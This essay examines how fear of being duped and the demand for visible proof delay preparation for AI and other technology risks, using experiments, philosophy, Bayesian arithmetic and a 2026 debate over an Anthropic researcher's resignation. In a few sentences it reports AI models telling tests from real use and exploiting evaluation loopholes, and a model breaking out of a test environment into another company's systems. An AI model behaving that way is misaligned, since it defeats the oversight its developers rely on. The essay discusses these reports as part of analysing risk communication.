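# Fear of being duped and the demand for visible proof as barriers to preparing for catastrophic technology risks

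## The two tendencies and the argument about AI

Fear of being duped and the demand for visible proof are two psychological tendencies that can keep people from preparing for a disaster. Fear of being duped is the desire to avoid being taken advantage of in a way that one's own decision helped make possible. The demand for visible proof is the tendency to believe in a threat, or act on it, only after seeing it or its effects for oneself. Both can strongly affect how people respond to warnings about new technologies, because those who give the warnings often make money from the technology and nobody has yet seen the worst of the harm they describe. Much of the current dispute over such warnings is about artificial intelligence (AI).

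Both tendencies are common. Suppose a woman gets a call from someone who says he works for her bank and that her account is being emptied. She hangs up because the call sounds like the frauds she has read about, and usually she is right. If the caller really did work for the bank, she loses the money, but she did not hand it over herself, and that difference matters to people more than the sums alone would suggest. Psychologists have studied this fear of being duped in the laboratory, and some call its strong form sugrophobia. The demand for visible proof can be seen in a man who has heard for years that hard disks fail, but starts backing up his files only the week after his own disk dies. He ignored the advice because he had never lost anything, not because he thought it was a trick.

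Preparation means spending money, effort or other resources before a harm occurs, on things such as safeguards, laws, research, reserves and emergency plans. This definition leaves out precautions that require no resources, because hardly anyone needs persuading to take them.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) defined the term roughly this way in 2016, but readers kept taking it to mean something smaller. To correct them, Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the change after the Black Death or either world war. Much impressive technology does not meet that standard.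 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), noted that AI already made widespread surveillance possible, but judged that such effects still fell far short of it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds a stricter test, that machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and describes the transformation as plausible but still to come.

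### False alarms, misses and the price of preparing

Someone deciding whether to act on a warning can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning or protective action about a danger that isn't real, and a miss is a failure to warn or act when the danger is real. With the same evidence, a lower threshold for acting means more false alarms and fewer misses, so the sensible threshold depends on how much harm each error does.

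A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose the probability that a danger is real is p = 5%, and that a real danger would cost L = 1,000, in whatever unit one likes. Preparation costs C = 10, which someone has to pay whether or not the danger is real, and it averts the loss with probability r = 0.3. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of p × L = 50. Preparing removes, on average,

p × r × L = 0.05 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 15

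of that loss, at a price of 10. It is worth doing, with 5 to spare.

Preparing will rarely look worth doing, though. Imagine a government that prepares for 1,000 separate dangers with these numbers. In 950 cases the danger was never real, and the government has paid for a false alarm. In 35 the danger is real but the preparation fails. In the remaining 15 the preparation works, so the disaster does not happen and there is little to point at. The government has spent 10,000 to save 15,000, which is a good bargain, but in 985 cases it has nothing to show for its money. A voter who judges the policy by one case will almost always conclude that the government was duped.

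The two tendencies enter the calculation at different places. Fear of being duped works mostly on p. With the other numbers fixed, preparation pays only if p is above C ÷ (r × L), about 3.3%. A listener who hears "5%" from someone she distrusts, and marks it down to 2%, gets a benefit of 6 for a cost of 10 and declines, and her arithmetic is fine. The demand for visible proof works on timing. Proof will push p up, but r may fall in the meantime, because some measures take years to put in place. If r reaches zero before the proof arrives, then being certain of the danger is no help at all. (Waiting also has a value of its own, since it can spare people the cost of false alarms.)

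The calculation is limited because nobody can look up p or r for a new technology. It also adds losses together as if a loss of 1,000 were exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of 10, which is doubtful if nobody recovers from the larger loss.

### Clifford and James

Long before anyone worried about AI, philosophers argued about how much evidence to ask for. The best-known exchange began in the Victorian era with a paper that the mathematician William Kingdon Clifford presented to the Metaphysical Society, a debating group that Tennyson and his friends had founded. Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876* describes Clifford as the group's youngest member and possibly its most controversial.

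Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He talks himself out of his doubts by telling himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, and that Providence will look after the families on board. He watches it leave with a light heart and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths even though his belief was sincere, because he had no right to it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford draws from this and a companion case the rule that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

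Clifford's examples apply the rule to misses as well as false alarms, though people tend to remember it as a defence of doubt. The shipowner commits a miss because he is reassured that his ship has not sunk yet, which is a very pure form of the demand for visible proof. In the false alarm, a group of agitators publicly accuse their neighbours of stealing children, and a commission finds the accused innocent on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained. Clifford condemns both parties for the same failure to inquire. But he concedes that in many cases we have a duty to act on probabilities even though the evidence does not yet justify belief, partly because acting is how we get better evidence. A follower of Clifford could therefore pay the 10 in the example above without believing that the danger is real.

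Clifford also did not think that anyone could get by on direct experience alone. In his example, a burnt child dreads the fire because it assumes that today's fire is like yesterday's, which goes beyond anything the child has seen.

The American philosopher and psychologist William James replied to Clifford two decades later in *The Will to Believe* (1896), a lecture defending religious faith. Its seventh section separates two duties that are easily confused, believing truth and avoiding error. A person who believes nothing avoids every error but also misses every truth. James argues that evidence cannot settle how much weight to give each duty. He thinks Clifford's emphasis on avoiding error comes from temperament, a "private horror of becoming a dupe" that Clifford has mistaken for a principle. James admits to the same horror, but he holds that "worse things than being duped may happen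 to a man in this world", and compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

In the terms used above, James points out that a rule against false alarms leads to more misses, even if the person following it refuses to consider them.

James defended belief ahead of the evidence only where a choice is what he called genuine, so his argument is not a general licence for believing alarming things. In a genuine choice, both alternatives are live possibilities for the person choosing, the stakes are high or the chance will not come again, and the choice is forced, meaning that there is no way to avoid choosing. "Accept this truth or go without it" is a forced choice, but someone told to "call my theory true or call it false" can decline to do either. Where nothing forces the choice, James thought it right to wait. He put nearly all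 scientific questions in this class (it made no difference to most of his audience whether they had a theory of X-rays), and he thought that even in human affairs generally, the need to act is seldom so urgent that a false belief to act on is better than none. In the preface to *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897), which collected the lecture, he agreed that most people need more caution rather than more faith, but he was addressing academics, who he thought had the opposite problem.

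William James argued that when a choice is forced, waiting is also a risk. He compared it to a man who puts off proposing to a woman until he is sure she will prove an angel, and who loses her just as he would have by marrying someone else.

Only part of James's argument carries over to disasters. Princeton University's course notes on *The Will to Believe* point out that he exempts questions that evidence can decide, and that he never really considers the case that mattered most to Clifford, in which other people's well-being depends on what one believes. Whether a technology is dangerous is a question of fact, and other people's lives depend on the answer, so nothing in James entitles anyone to believe in the danger because it feels right. Zamulinski's *The Cliffordian Virtue* also defends Clifford, arguing that recent criticisms of him seldom succeed. The point about forced choices does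 carry over. If a safeguard has to be in place by a certain date, then by that date people will either have built it or not, whatever they think about the evidence. Here the two men are closer than their reputations suggest. Clifford permits action without belief, while James measures belief by willingness to act, so for him the person who pays the 10 already believes a little.

James also saw why high stakes alone persuade nobody. Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of infinite happiness justifies a finite sacrifice, leaves most people unmoved, and James observes that a self-proclaimed messiah could write to us with the same logic. If L is large enough, the calculation justifies any C. Many people hear warnings about AI as demands for money justified by a very large number. The proper reply is that p must have some basis, which again raises the question of whom to believe.

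### The argument in four steps

In September 2026 the news site Axios described both tendencies at work on AI. Tell Americans that today's AI will transform their lives, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and many consult their own experience and wonder what the fuss is about. When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed the technology up, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. Put in order, the argument that such observations suggest is this:

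1. People discount warnings that look like hype.
2. They take a threat seriously only once they see it.
3. Visible proof of danger from transformative AI may come later than preparation must begin.
4. So preparation starts too late.

Because step 3 contains only a "may", the conclusion should strictly be that preparation is liable to start too late. Step 1 makes a separate claim from step 2. People can learn of a danger they have not seen by listening to someone who knows more, and step 1 is the claim that this route is partly blocked. Some people would block it deliberately. *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, advises public service organisations to be highly sceptical of AI companies' claims about what their products will be able to do.

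Step 2 raises the question of what there is to see. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI progress to a racing car that looks the same from the trackside at 150 miles an hour as at 400. Only a technically skilled observer who is watching closely can tell the difference.

Step 3 is about the order of events. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Harms from AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities are well documented, while the case for some future dangers rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report finds that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in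 evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. Axios also notes that the big laboratories work with new models weeks before anyone outside does.

An earlier version of the argument, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), has influenced people who work on AI safety. It starts from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke began to fill a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky interprets this as people holding back for fear of looking foolish. He argues that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially safe, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. He expects no such alarm for AI with general human-level abilities, only signs that people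 can keep disputing until very near the end. He adds that even insiders misjudge timing, as when Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. The fear of embarrassment in front of others is related to the fear of being duped but differs from it, because a person can be duped in private. Katja Grace's reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), disputes that people wait for one signal. She argues that they usually respond to risks as evidence accumulates and discussion grows, with a few brave ones speaking up early and accepting the embarrassment.

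A weak public response also has rival explanations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talk of extinction fails to mobilise people partly because they avoid reminders of death. This would hold even if they trusted the speaker completely.

Writers on catastrophe often speak of "low-probability, high-impact" risks, but whether the probability is low for AI is disputed. Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2036 at 10% or more, a view that Muehlhauser called very contentious. That figure is for the technology arriving, not for its going badly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject scenarios in which AI leaps ahead very quickly. They see no need to plan beyond the next stage of development because they expect to be better placed to prepare once that stage arrives. The 5% in the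 worked example is only an illustration. At 1% the same preparation would be worth 3, and at 10% it would be worth 30, so two people who agree on every other number can disagree about whether to spend the 10, even if neither fears looking foolish or insists on seeing the danger first.

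## Fear of being duped and how it differs from ordinary caution

Someone who ignores a warning may simply think the danger is unlikely, which is ordinary caution. Fear of being duped is an additional reluctance that shows when people turn down a risk because another person might cheat them, but accept a risk with the same odds and stakes when only luck is involved. Psychologists and economists have looked for this difference in experiments, but nearly all of the experiments are about money, so it isn't clear that the results apply to warnings about disasters.

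### What it takes to feel duped

Vohs, Baumeister and Chin, in *Feeling Duped* (2007), define the feeling as an unpleasant response to perceiving that someone has taken advantage of you, partly because of your own decisions. They mostly have in mind exchanges of money or goods.

To feel duped, a person must believe that somebody else gained unfairly at their expense. In *The Sucker Norm*, Tess Wilkinson-Ryan (2009) compares two people who buy lottery tickets. The one who loses the draw doesn't feel like a sucker, but the one who discovers that the ticket was fake does, although both lost only the price of a ticket. The victim must also have contributed to the loss. If a thief takes your wallet, you are angry, but if your babysitter takes it, you have also been a fool, because you trusted her.

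Victims blame themselves for that contribution because they could have decided otherwise, so they feel shame as well as anger at the cheat. Onlookers can be just as harsh. Knowable Magazine's *The sucker's dilemma* describes a 2014 study in which Wilkinson-Ryan asked who was at fault when a credit card agreement had unfair terms hidden in its fine print. Most people blamed the customer for not reading it properly, even though many of them also thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to find such terms.

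The definition refers to a perception, so people can feel duped when nobody has cheated them, and the victim of a successful swindle may feel fine.

Vohs and her colleagues expect people to be more vigilant when the other side knows much more than they do or has a lot to gain. The researchers also expect cheating to be more likely under those conditions. An exceptionally large payoff, for instance, might make it worthwhile to defraud even a long-term business partner. Some extra suspicion of a well-informed seller who stands to gain a fortune is therefore sensible and doesn't by itself show bias.

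They also propose that people differ fairly stably in how strongly they want to avoid being a sucker. They call this motive sugrophobia, whether it is weak or strong. People high in it are sceptical of possible deals, while people low in it may not notice when someone has duped them. Vohs told Knowable Magazine that the trait is useful in moderation.

### Betting on a stranger and betting on a bowl of marbles

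*Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) is probably the most careful attempt to separate this fear from ordinary dislike of risk. Its 145 participants, recruited around Boston, each played one of three games. In each game, a decision maker chose between a sure $10 and a risky option that paid either $15 or $8.

In the trust game, if the decision maker took the chance, an anonymous partner chose whether to give each of them $15 or keep $22 and leave $8. The second game had the same possible payoffs for both people as the first, but the experimenters decided the outcome by drawing a marble from a bowl. The third game had no partner.

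Bohnet and Zeckhauser didn't ask people whether they would take the chance. They asked for the lowest probability of the good outcome at which they would take it. The true probability was already fixed, or depended on what the partners had chosen, and people took the gamble only if it met their minimum, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have answered

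(10 − 8) ÷ (15 − 8) = 2/7, or about 29%.

With the marbles, the average answer was 32% when there was a passive partner and 37% when there was none, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the trust game, the average answer was 54%. Nine of the 31 partners (29%) chose to share, so on average people required strangers to share at nearly twice the actual rate.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much betrayal hurts. For someone who is otherwise neutral about risk, an answer of 54% makes sense if ending up with $8 because of a cheat feels like ending up with about $4, so that a loss of $2 feels like a loss of nearly $6.

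Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this extra loss a betrayal cost, but they admit that the gap could also arise because people dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger, or owing their winnings to someone's kindness. They prefer their own explanation because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had abused their trust. Those experiments show that people resent betrayal, but they are weaker evidence that resentment caused the gap here.

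*Betrayal Aversion* (2008), by Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, also found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States generally demanded better odds to take a risk on a person than on chance. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* puts the difference at 10 to 20 percentage points in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

Betrayal aversion appears on average under some conditions, but some evidence points the other way. According to *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020), many people who choose to trust a stranger in such games would refuse an equivalent lottery. The method may affect the results, since stating a minimum probability is an odd task, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser say they can't rule out that it changes behaviour.

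### Sixty dollars or thirty-seven

A simpler experiment helps explain the gap. In *Why We Hate Being Scammed*, Wilkinson-Ryan describes how psychologists asked people to imagine having $100 to invest in a company. There was an 80% chance of getting the money back, a 15% chance of doubling it and a 5% chance of losing it all, so investing $100 would return $110 on average. Participants who read that the 5% was the chance of weak consumer demand invested $60, while those who read that it was the chance that the founders were frauds invested $37.

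The original study is almost certainly the first of three in Effron and Miller's *Reducing exposure to trust-related risks to avoid self-blame* (2011), since the design is the same, though Wilkinson-Ryan doesn't name the psychologists. In the other two, people risked points in a game whose outcome depended on either another participant or chance. Wilkinson-Ryan's *Don't let them fool you* describes the game in dollars instead of points. A player could keep $10 or pass it on for a 70% chance of getting back $15 and a 30% chance of getting back $8. Passing it on was worth $12.90 on average, but people were less willing to do it when they thought a person, rather than chance, would decide the outcome.

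Effron and Miller found no sign that people thought a loss was more likely when it depended on trust, or that they simply hated losses that enriched somebody else. Instead, the more participants expected to blame themselves, the more they held back. This finding is correlational and the $100 was hypothetical, but the finding matches the 2007 definition well.

Effron and Miller also found that people who lost because someone broke their trust blamed themselves more than people who lost by chance, and took fewer risks afterwards. But self-blame doesn't always make people more cautious. In *Sucker Rumination*, an experiment in which researchers told some participants they had recently been duped, those who tended to blame themselves most harshly were the least likely to avoid the source of the deception.

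Withdrawals after Bernie Madoff's investment fraud was exposed in 2008 also offer some evidence that fear of being duped affects real financial decisions. People in areas where many of his clients lived withdrew $363 billion from investment advisers, according to Knowable Magazine's account of a 2017 study. They withdrew more than people in similar economic circumstances elsewhere and moved much of the money into banks, and many probably missed the stock market's recovery. But ordinary caution could explain part of this, because seeing a neighbour lose everything to an adviser is also a reason to think advisers are riskier.

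### Doing less because a partner is lazy

Psychologists have described a related tendency in group work, called the sucker effect, in which people reduce their own effort when they think others are free riding on it. In Norbert Kerr's 1983 experiments, participants squeezed rubber balls to pump air for 30 seconds and earned money according to how much they and an unseen partner pumped. People who thought their partner was weak pumped hard to make up for it. People who thought their partner was able but lazy slacked off, even though they earned less by doing so. Wilkinson-Ryan adds that this held for the men, while for the women it made no significant difference whether the partner was lazy or incapable.

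The sucker effect can occur without anyone making a false claim. Everyone in Kerr's experiments agreed about what the task was worth. The effect could hold back preparation even among people who fully accept a warning, if they think others could contribute but won't. It might not stop them from supporting a rule that binds everyone. Wilkinson-Ryan gives the example of a smoker who won't be the only one to stop smoking in bars but would vote for a ban.

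Greed is also a strong alternative explanation for why people withhold contributions. According to Wilkinson-Ryan, several studies that compared the two motives found that people held back more because they hoped to profit from others than because they feared being exploited.

Her own attempt to provoke the fear directly had modest results. She had 83 people read a story online about a man who loses $10, either to a swindler with a sad tale or to a thief who breaks into his gym locker. They then imagined that someone was dividing $10 and offering them a share. If they rejected the offer, both would get nothing. The smallest share they would accept averaged $3.94 among readers of the swindle story and $2.44 among readers of the theft story. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in whether they would accept an offer of $2, and the effect disappeared if they did another task in between.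 A replication gave the same pattern, which suggests that a story can provoke the fear only briefly.

*Measuring the motivation to avoid duping* (Madrigal, Wardley and Armstrong Soule, 2021) develops a questionnaire, over eight studies, to measure lasting differences in how strongly people want to avoid being duped. It covers how suspicious people are of sellers, how bad they expect to feel if a seller fools them, and how much they try to detect deception. High scorers were more vigilant, trusted strangers less and cared more about appearing perfect. In a game with real money, they invested less after someone had duped them. The scale is about buyers, so we can't infer from a high score how a person would respond to a flood warning.

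### Loss aversion, distrust and cynicism

These experiments make it easier to distinguish fear of being duped from related concepts such as loss aversion, which means weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Loss aversion can explain why someone refuses a gamble, but not why she refuses to trust a stranger yet accepts a draw from a bowl of marbles when losing would leave her with $8 instead of $10 in both cases.

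General distrust is a low opinion of how often people are honest. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's question was meant to exclude it, because people could name the same minimum whether they thought one stranger in ten was honest or nine in ten. The investment study excluded it by stating the odds. Madrigal and colleagues' high scorers suggest that distrust and the fear of being duped go together in everyday life, but they call for different remedies. A good track record should win over someone who is merely distrustful, while someone who dreads feeling like a fool may still refuse when she knows the odds are good.

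Cynicism is the belief that people act out of self-interest whatever they say. A thorough cynic may have little fear of being duped, because exploitation doesn't surprise him. Wilkinson-Ryan makes a similar point about power in *Don't let them fool you*. If her university underpaid her, she would be frustrated but not humiliated, since powerful institutions do that sort of thing. She would feel humiliated if students lied to her to get leniency. If she is right that this reaction is common, a false warning from a giant company might annoy people more than it shames them, and fear of being duped would then explain less of their response than one might think.

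### Are people too gullible or too sceptical?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. On his account, we compare what we hear with what we already believe, look for signs that the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and tend to reject a message when we are unsure. Most attempts at mass persuasion therefore fail, and people more often go wrong by rejecting something true than by believing something false. Experience may not correct this, because people usually find out when they have trusted a swindler but rarely learn what they missed by turning away an honest stranger.

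Research on fraud seems to point the other way. US consumers lost nearly $200 billion to fraud in 2024, according to a Federal Trade Commission estimate cited in Knowable Magazine. *Financial frauds’ victim profiles in developing countries* lists gullibility, which it describes as trusting on too little evidence, among the main psychological reasons people become victims. *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation* found that US adults were more vulnerable if they were easy to persuade and insensitive to signs that someone was untrustworthy. Those with little social support or poor mental health were also more vulnerable, so gullibility is only one factor.

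*In their own words* reports that when fraud victims were asked what could have prevented the fraud, being more distrusting or less gullible was only the eighth most common answer, behind answers such as thinking more carefully. People who feel sure they are immune to fraud may be in particular danger. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* cites a finding that 95.2% of the victims of one telephone fraud, known as "It's Me", had said they would not be scammed.

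Studies of victims can't settle the dispute, because they leave out all the honest offers that people refused. The two sides are also less opposed than they look, since a person who is bad at judging who is honest will both trust swindlers and refuse real help. In *Why We Hate Being Scammed*, Wilkinson-Ryan recounts that her grandparents, who were in the early stages of cognitive decline, turned away the drivers who brought their meals and refused home helpers for fear of theft. That help would have let them live independently for longer, which was what they most wanted. Making people like them more suspicious would protect them from some swindlers but also lead them to refuse more help. Getting better at judging who is honest would reduce both errors.

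How gullible people are in general doesn't show whether they are too sceptical of warnings, because that depends on how many of the warnings are genuine. Hardly any emails from strangers offering a fortune are genuine, so deleting them all is a good policy, but people disagree about what share of warnings about new technologies is genuine.

### What someone loses by heeding a false warning

The argument about AI begins with the claim that people discount warnings that look like hype. The experiments support this claim only if heeding a false warning feels like falling for a fraud. It clearly would for a man who buys expensive security software after a frightening call from its seller, because he has lost money by helping someone take advantage of him. Other losses are less like a purchase. A family that evacuates for a storm that never comes loses a weekend and some petrol. An official who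 orders the evacuation may lose her reputation, and a voter who supports a new safety law may lose almost nothing measurable.

Most false alarms are not cases of duping under the 2007 definition, because a forecaster who makes an honest mistake has not taken advantage of anyone. People who feel duped afterwards must believe that the warner gained something from being believed, which is why a warner's motives matter so much. Warnings from the companies that build a new technology do meet both conditions for vigilance, since the companies know more than the public and have a great deal of money at stake.

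The fear of being duped doesn't always favour inaction. A company that calls its product safe may be lying for profit, so a person who hates being duped has as much reason to doubt that claim as to doubt a warning. But ignoring a warning takes no visible act of trust, so people may forgive themselves for it more easily.

Suppose that heeding a false warning really does hurt in the way the experiments suggest. The worked example in the first section treated fear of being duped mainly as something that lowers p, the listener's estimate that the danger is real. Effron and Miller's results suggest another route, because their participants held back without thinking that a loss was any likelier. To allow for this, let D be the extra pain of having been fooled, in the same units as the other costs. A person feels it only if the danger turns out not to be real, so preparing is now worthwhile if

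p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × D.

With the earlier numbers (p = 5%, r = 0.3, L = 1,000 and C = 10), the left side is 15 and the right side is 10 + 0.95 × D. If D is more than about 5.3, the listener will decline to prepare even though she fully accepts the 5% estimate. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, betrayal made a loss feel almost three times as large. If the same were true here, a wasted 10 would feel like 30, so D would be 20. She would then prepare only if she thought the danger was at least 9.4% likely, compared with about 3.3% without the fear. A result from $2 stakes in a laboratory may not carry over to the cost of a safeguard, so these figures show only that an effect of this size would matter.

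Wilkinson-Ryan describes experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in 2003 that are closer to preparation than the money games, because they involved products meant to protect people. Participants preferred a car with no airbag to a safer car whose airbag would kill or injure someone in a small number of cases. They accepted a higher risk of death to avoid betrayal by a safety device, so the aversion can lead people to reject protection. But in these experiments, unlike in a false alarm, the danger was real and the safeguard was at fault.

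People may fear being duped even when the money at stake is the government's rather than their own. In a study that Wilkinson-Ryan reports in *Why We Hate Being Scammed*, people who would give a poor family more than $250 a month in food stamps would give only $210 in cash, and one explained that cash was too easy to abuse. But some participants may just have thought that the family needed food.

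Wilkinson-Ryan also suggests that responding to a false alarm can make someone feel like a sucker. In some of Darley and Latané's bystander experiments, people heard someone fall off a ladder outside the room. She thinks a person who goes to look and finds nothing wrong feels like a sucker for making an effort while everyone else stayed put. The experiments didn't measure whether helpers felt this way. Her suggestion also stretches the definition, because nobody has deceived the helper. Embarrassment in front of the others would explain the same behaviour.

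None of these experiments gave people a warning that might be a trick and measured how much they would spend on protection. The investment study could be adapted to test this. Participants would hear that a danger had a 5% chance of being real and could pay to protect themselves against it. Half would be told that if the warning was false, the scientists had made an honest mistake, and the other half that someone had invented the danger to make money. If loss aversion or general distrust explains people's reluctance to pay, both groups should pay the same amount, because the odds and the costs are the same. If Effron and Miller are right about self-blame, the second group should pay less.

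## Discounting warnings from interested or mistaken sources

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people whether a false warning is a lie or an honest mistake, so they have to judge the speaker themselves. Some of their suspicion is reasonable, and we can estimate how much.

### Checking the speaker

Mercier's claim that listeners look for signs of competence and goodwill builds on a theory he developed with several colleagues. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives these checks their name and points out that both qualities depend on the subject and the occasion. Its example is a woman called Joan, whose word on Japanese prints is usually reliable. If she wants to sell you a print, she knows as much about them as ever, but she has a reason to mislead you.

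Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us partly because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

Some psychologists think people automatically believe what they hear and check it only later, if at all. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true. Participants who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. If that is right, people should scrutinize a warning of disaster closely, because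 it matters so much whether it is true.

Three-year-olds already prefer to learn from people who are kind and who have been right before, and four-year-olds expect a dishonest person to tell them false things. But even trained adults are bad at spotting a lie from the way someone behaves, so listeners have to rely on what they can find out about a stranger, such as what he stands to gain and how often he has been right.

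### How much to discount

An interested source is someone who gains money, status or influence if a claim is believed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much to discount such a person's warning. The discount depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Take a listener who thinks a danger has a 5% chance of being real, as in the worked example in the first section. A disinterested source would warn her with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 9. After hearing the warning she should believe in the danger with probability

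(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14, or about 32%.

Now suppose the source profits from being believed and would warn with probability 0.6 even if there were no danger. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the same calculation gives 0.045 ÷ 0.615, or about 7%. She is right to react very differently to the two sources, even if they use identical words.

| Source | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
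|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 32% |
| Interested | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Sincere but unable to tell | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5% |
| Quieter about real dangers | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 3% |

A listener over-discounts the interested source's warning when she treats it as no evidence, or as evidence against the danger. With these numbers, treating it as no evidence is a small mistake, because her estimate stays at 5% when it should rise to 7%. Preparation in the earlier example was worthwhile above 3.3%, so she would prepare at either estimate. But if she decided that "they would say that" and lowered her estimate to 2%, she would not prepare.

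Dropping below 5% can be correct, as the last row of the table shows, but only if the source is more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear than when there is danger. A company with a dangerous product might keep quiet to avoid regulation, while a company with an unimpressive one might exaggerate its dangers. The first behavior has some precedent, since tobacco companies publicly denied for decades that smoking caused cancer. Someone who treats a company's warning as reassurance needs a reason to think that this company would keep quiet if its product were dangerous.

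The third row is about competence. If a person has no way of knowing whether the danger is real and would warn you either way, his warning gives you no information, even if he is sincere.

Many warnings that trace back to one source are also weaker evidence than they seem. Ten interested sources who had each examined the question separately would raise the listener's belief from 5% to about 75%. If nine of them got their opinion from the tenth, her belief should rise only to 7%.

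Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because their listeners are vigilant. If so, discounting also has a benefit that the arithmetic leaves out, because a public that gave every self-serving warning full weight would soon hear many more of them.

Nobody can look up the 0.6, and much of the argument about AI in the autumn of 2026 was in effect about how large that number is.

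### The Coxon resignation and the charge of criti-hype

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent about three years there and at its rival OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake.

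The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In his view the company was making a real effort, but it still had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's announcement got more than 115 million views, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

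Coxon had written that this was "not a marketing stunt". Many people thought it was at least somewhat like one, and many of them used the word "criti-hype". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) explains that the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was complaining about critics who take a company's boasts at face value and turn them into threats, but in 2026 people mostly used the word about the industry's own staff.

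Few of the better critics accused anyone of lying. Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, thinks their sincerity makes little difference. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He says the warnings help to sell it, "intentional or not". He points out that well-known figures in technology made similar pleas in an open letter in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed.

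This argument is better than the accusation of lying because it explains how money could distort what the public hears even if every speaker is honest. A company can easily tolerate employees whose fears make its product sound impressive, and reporters will quote them. A researcher who quits because the product is mediocre gets no headlines. The 0.6 would then describe how speakers are selected, so confirming that Hubinger is honest would not lower it.

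But neither Serazio nor the other critics show that the warnings brought in the money. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI impress investors, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that venture capitalists add billions every time someone predicts extinction. But AI also improved greatly over those years, which would have attracted investors anyway. Serazio calls AI deeply unpopular, so if the warnings are advertising, they have not made the public like it.

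The science writer Philip Ball (2026) attacks the speakers' competence in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He grants that both men spoke in good faith but complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might lead to extinction, he cited a recent episode in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Ball says he could have made up that story himself, with no inside knowledge. He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

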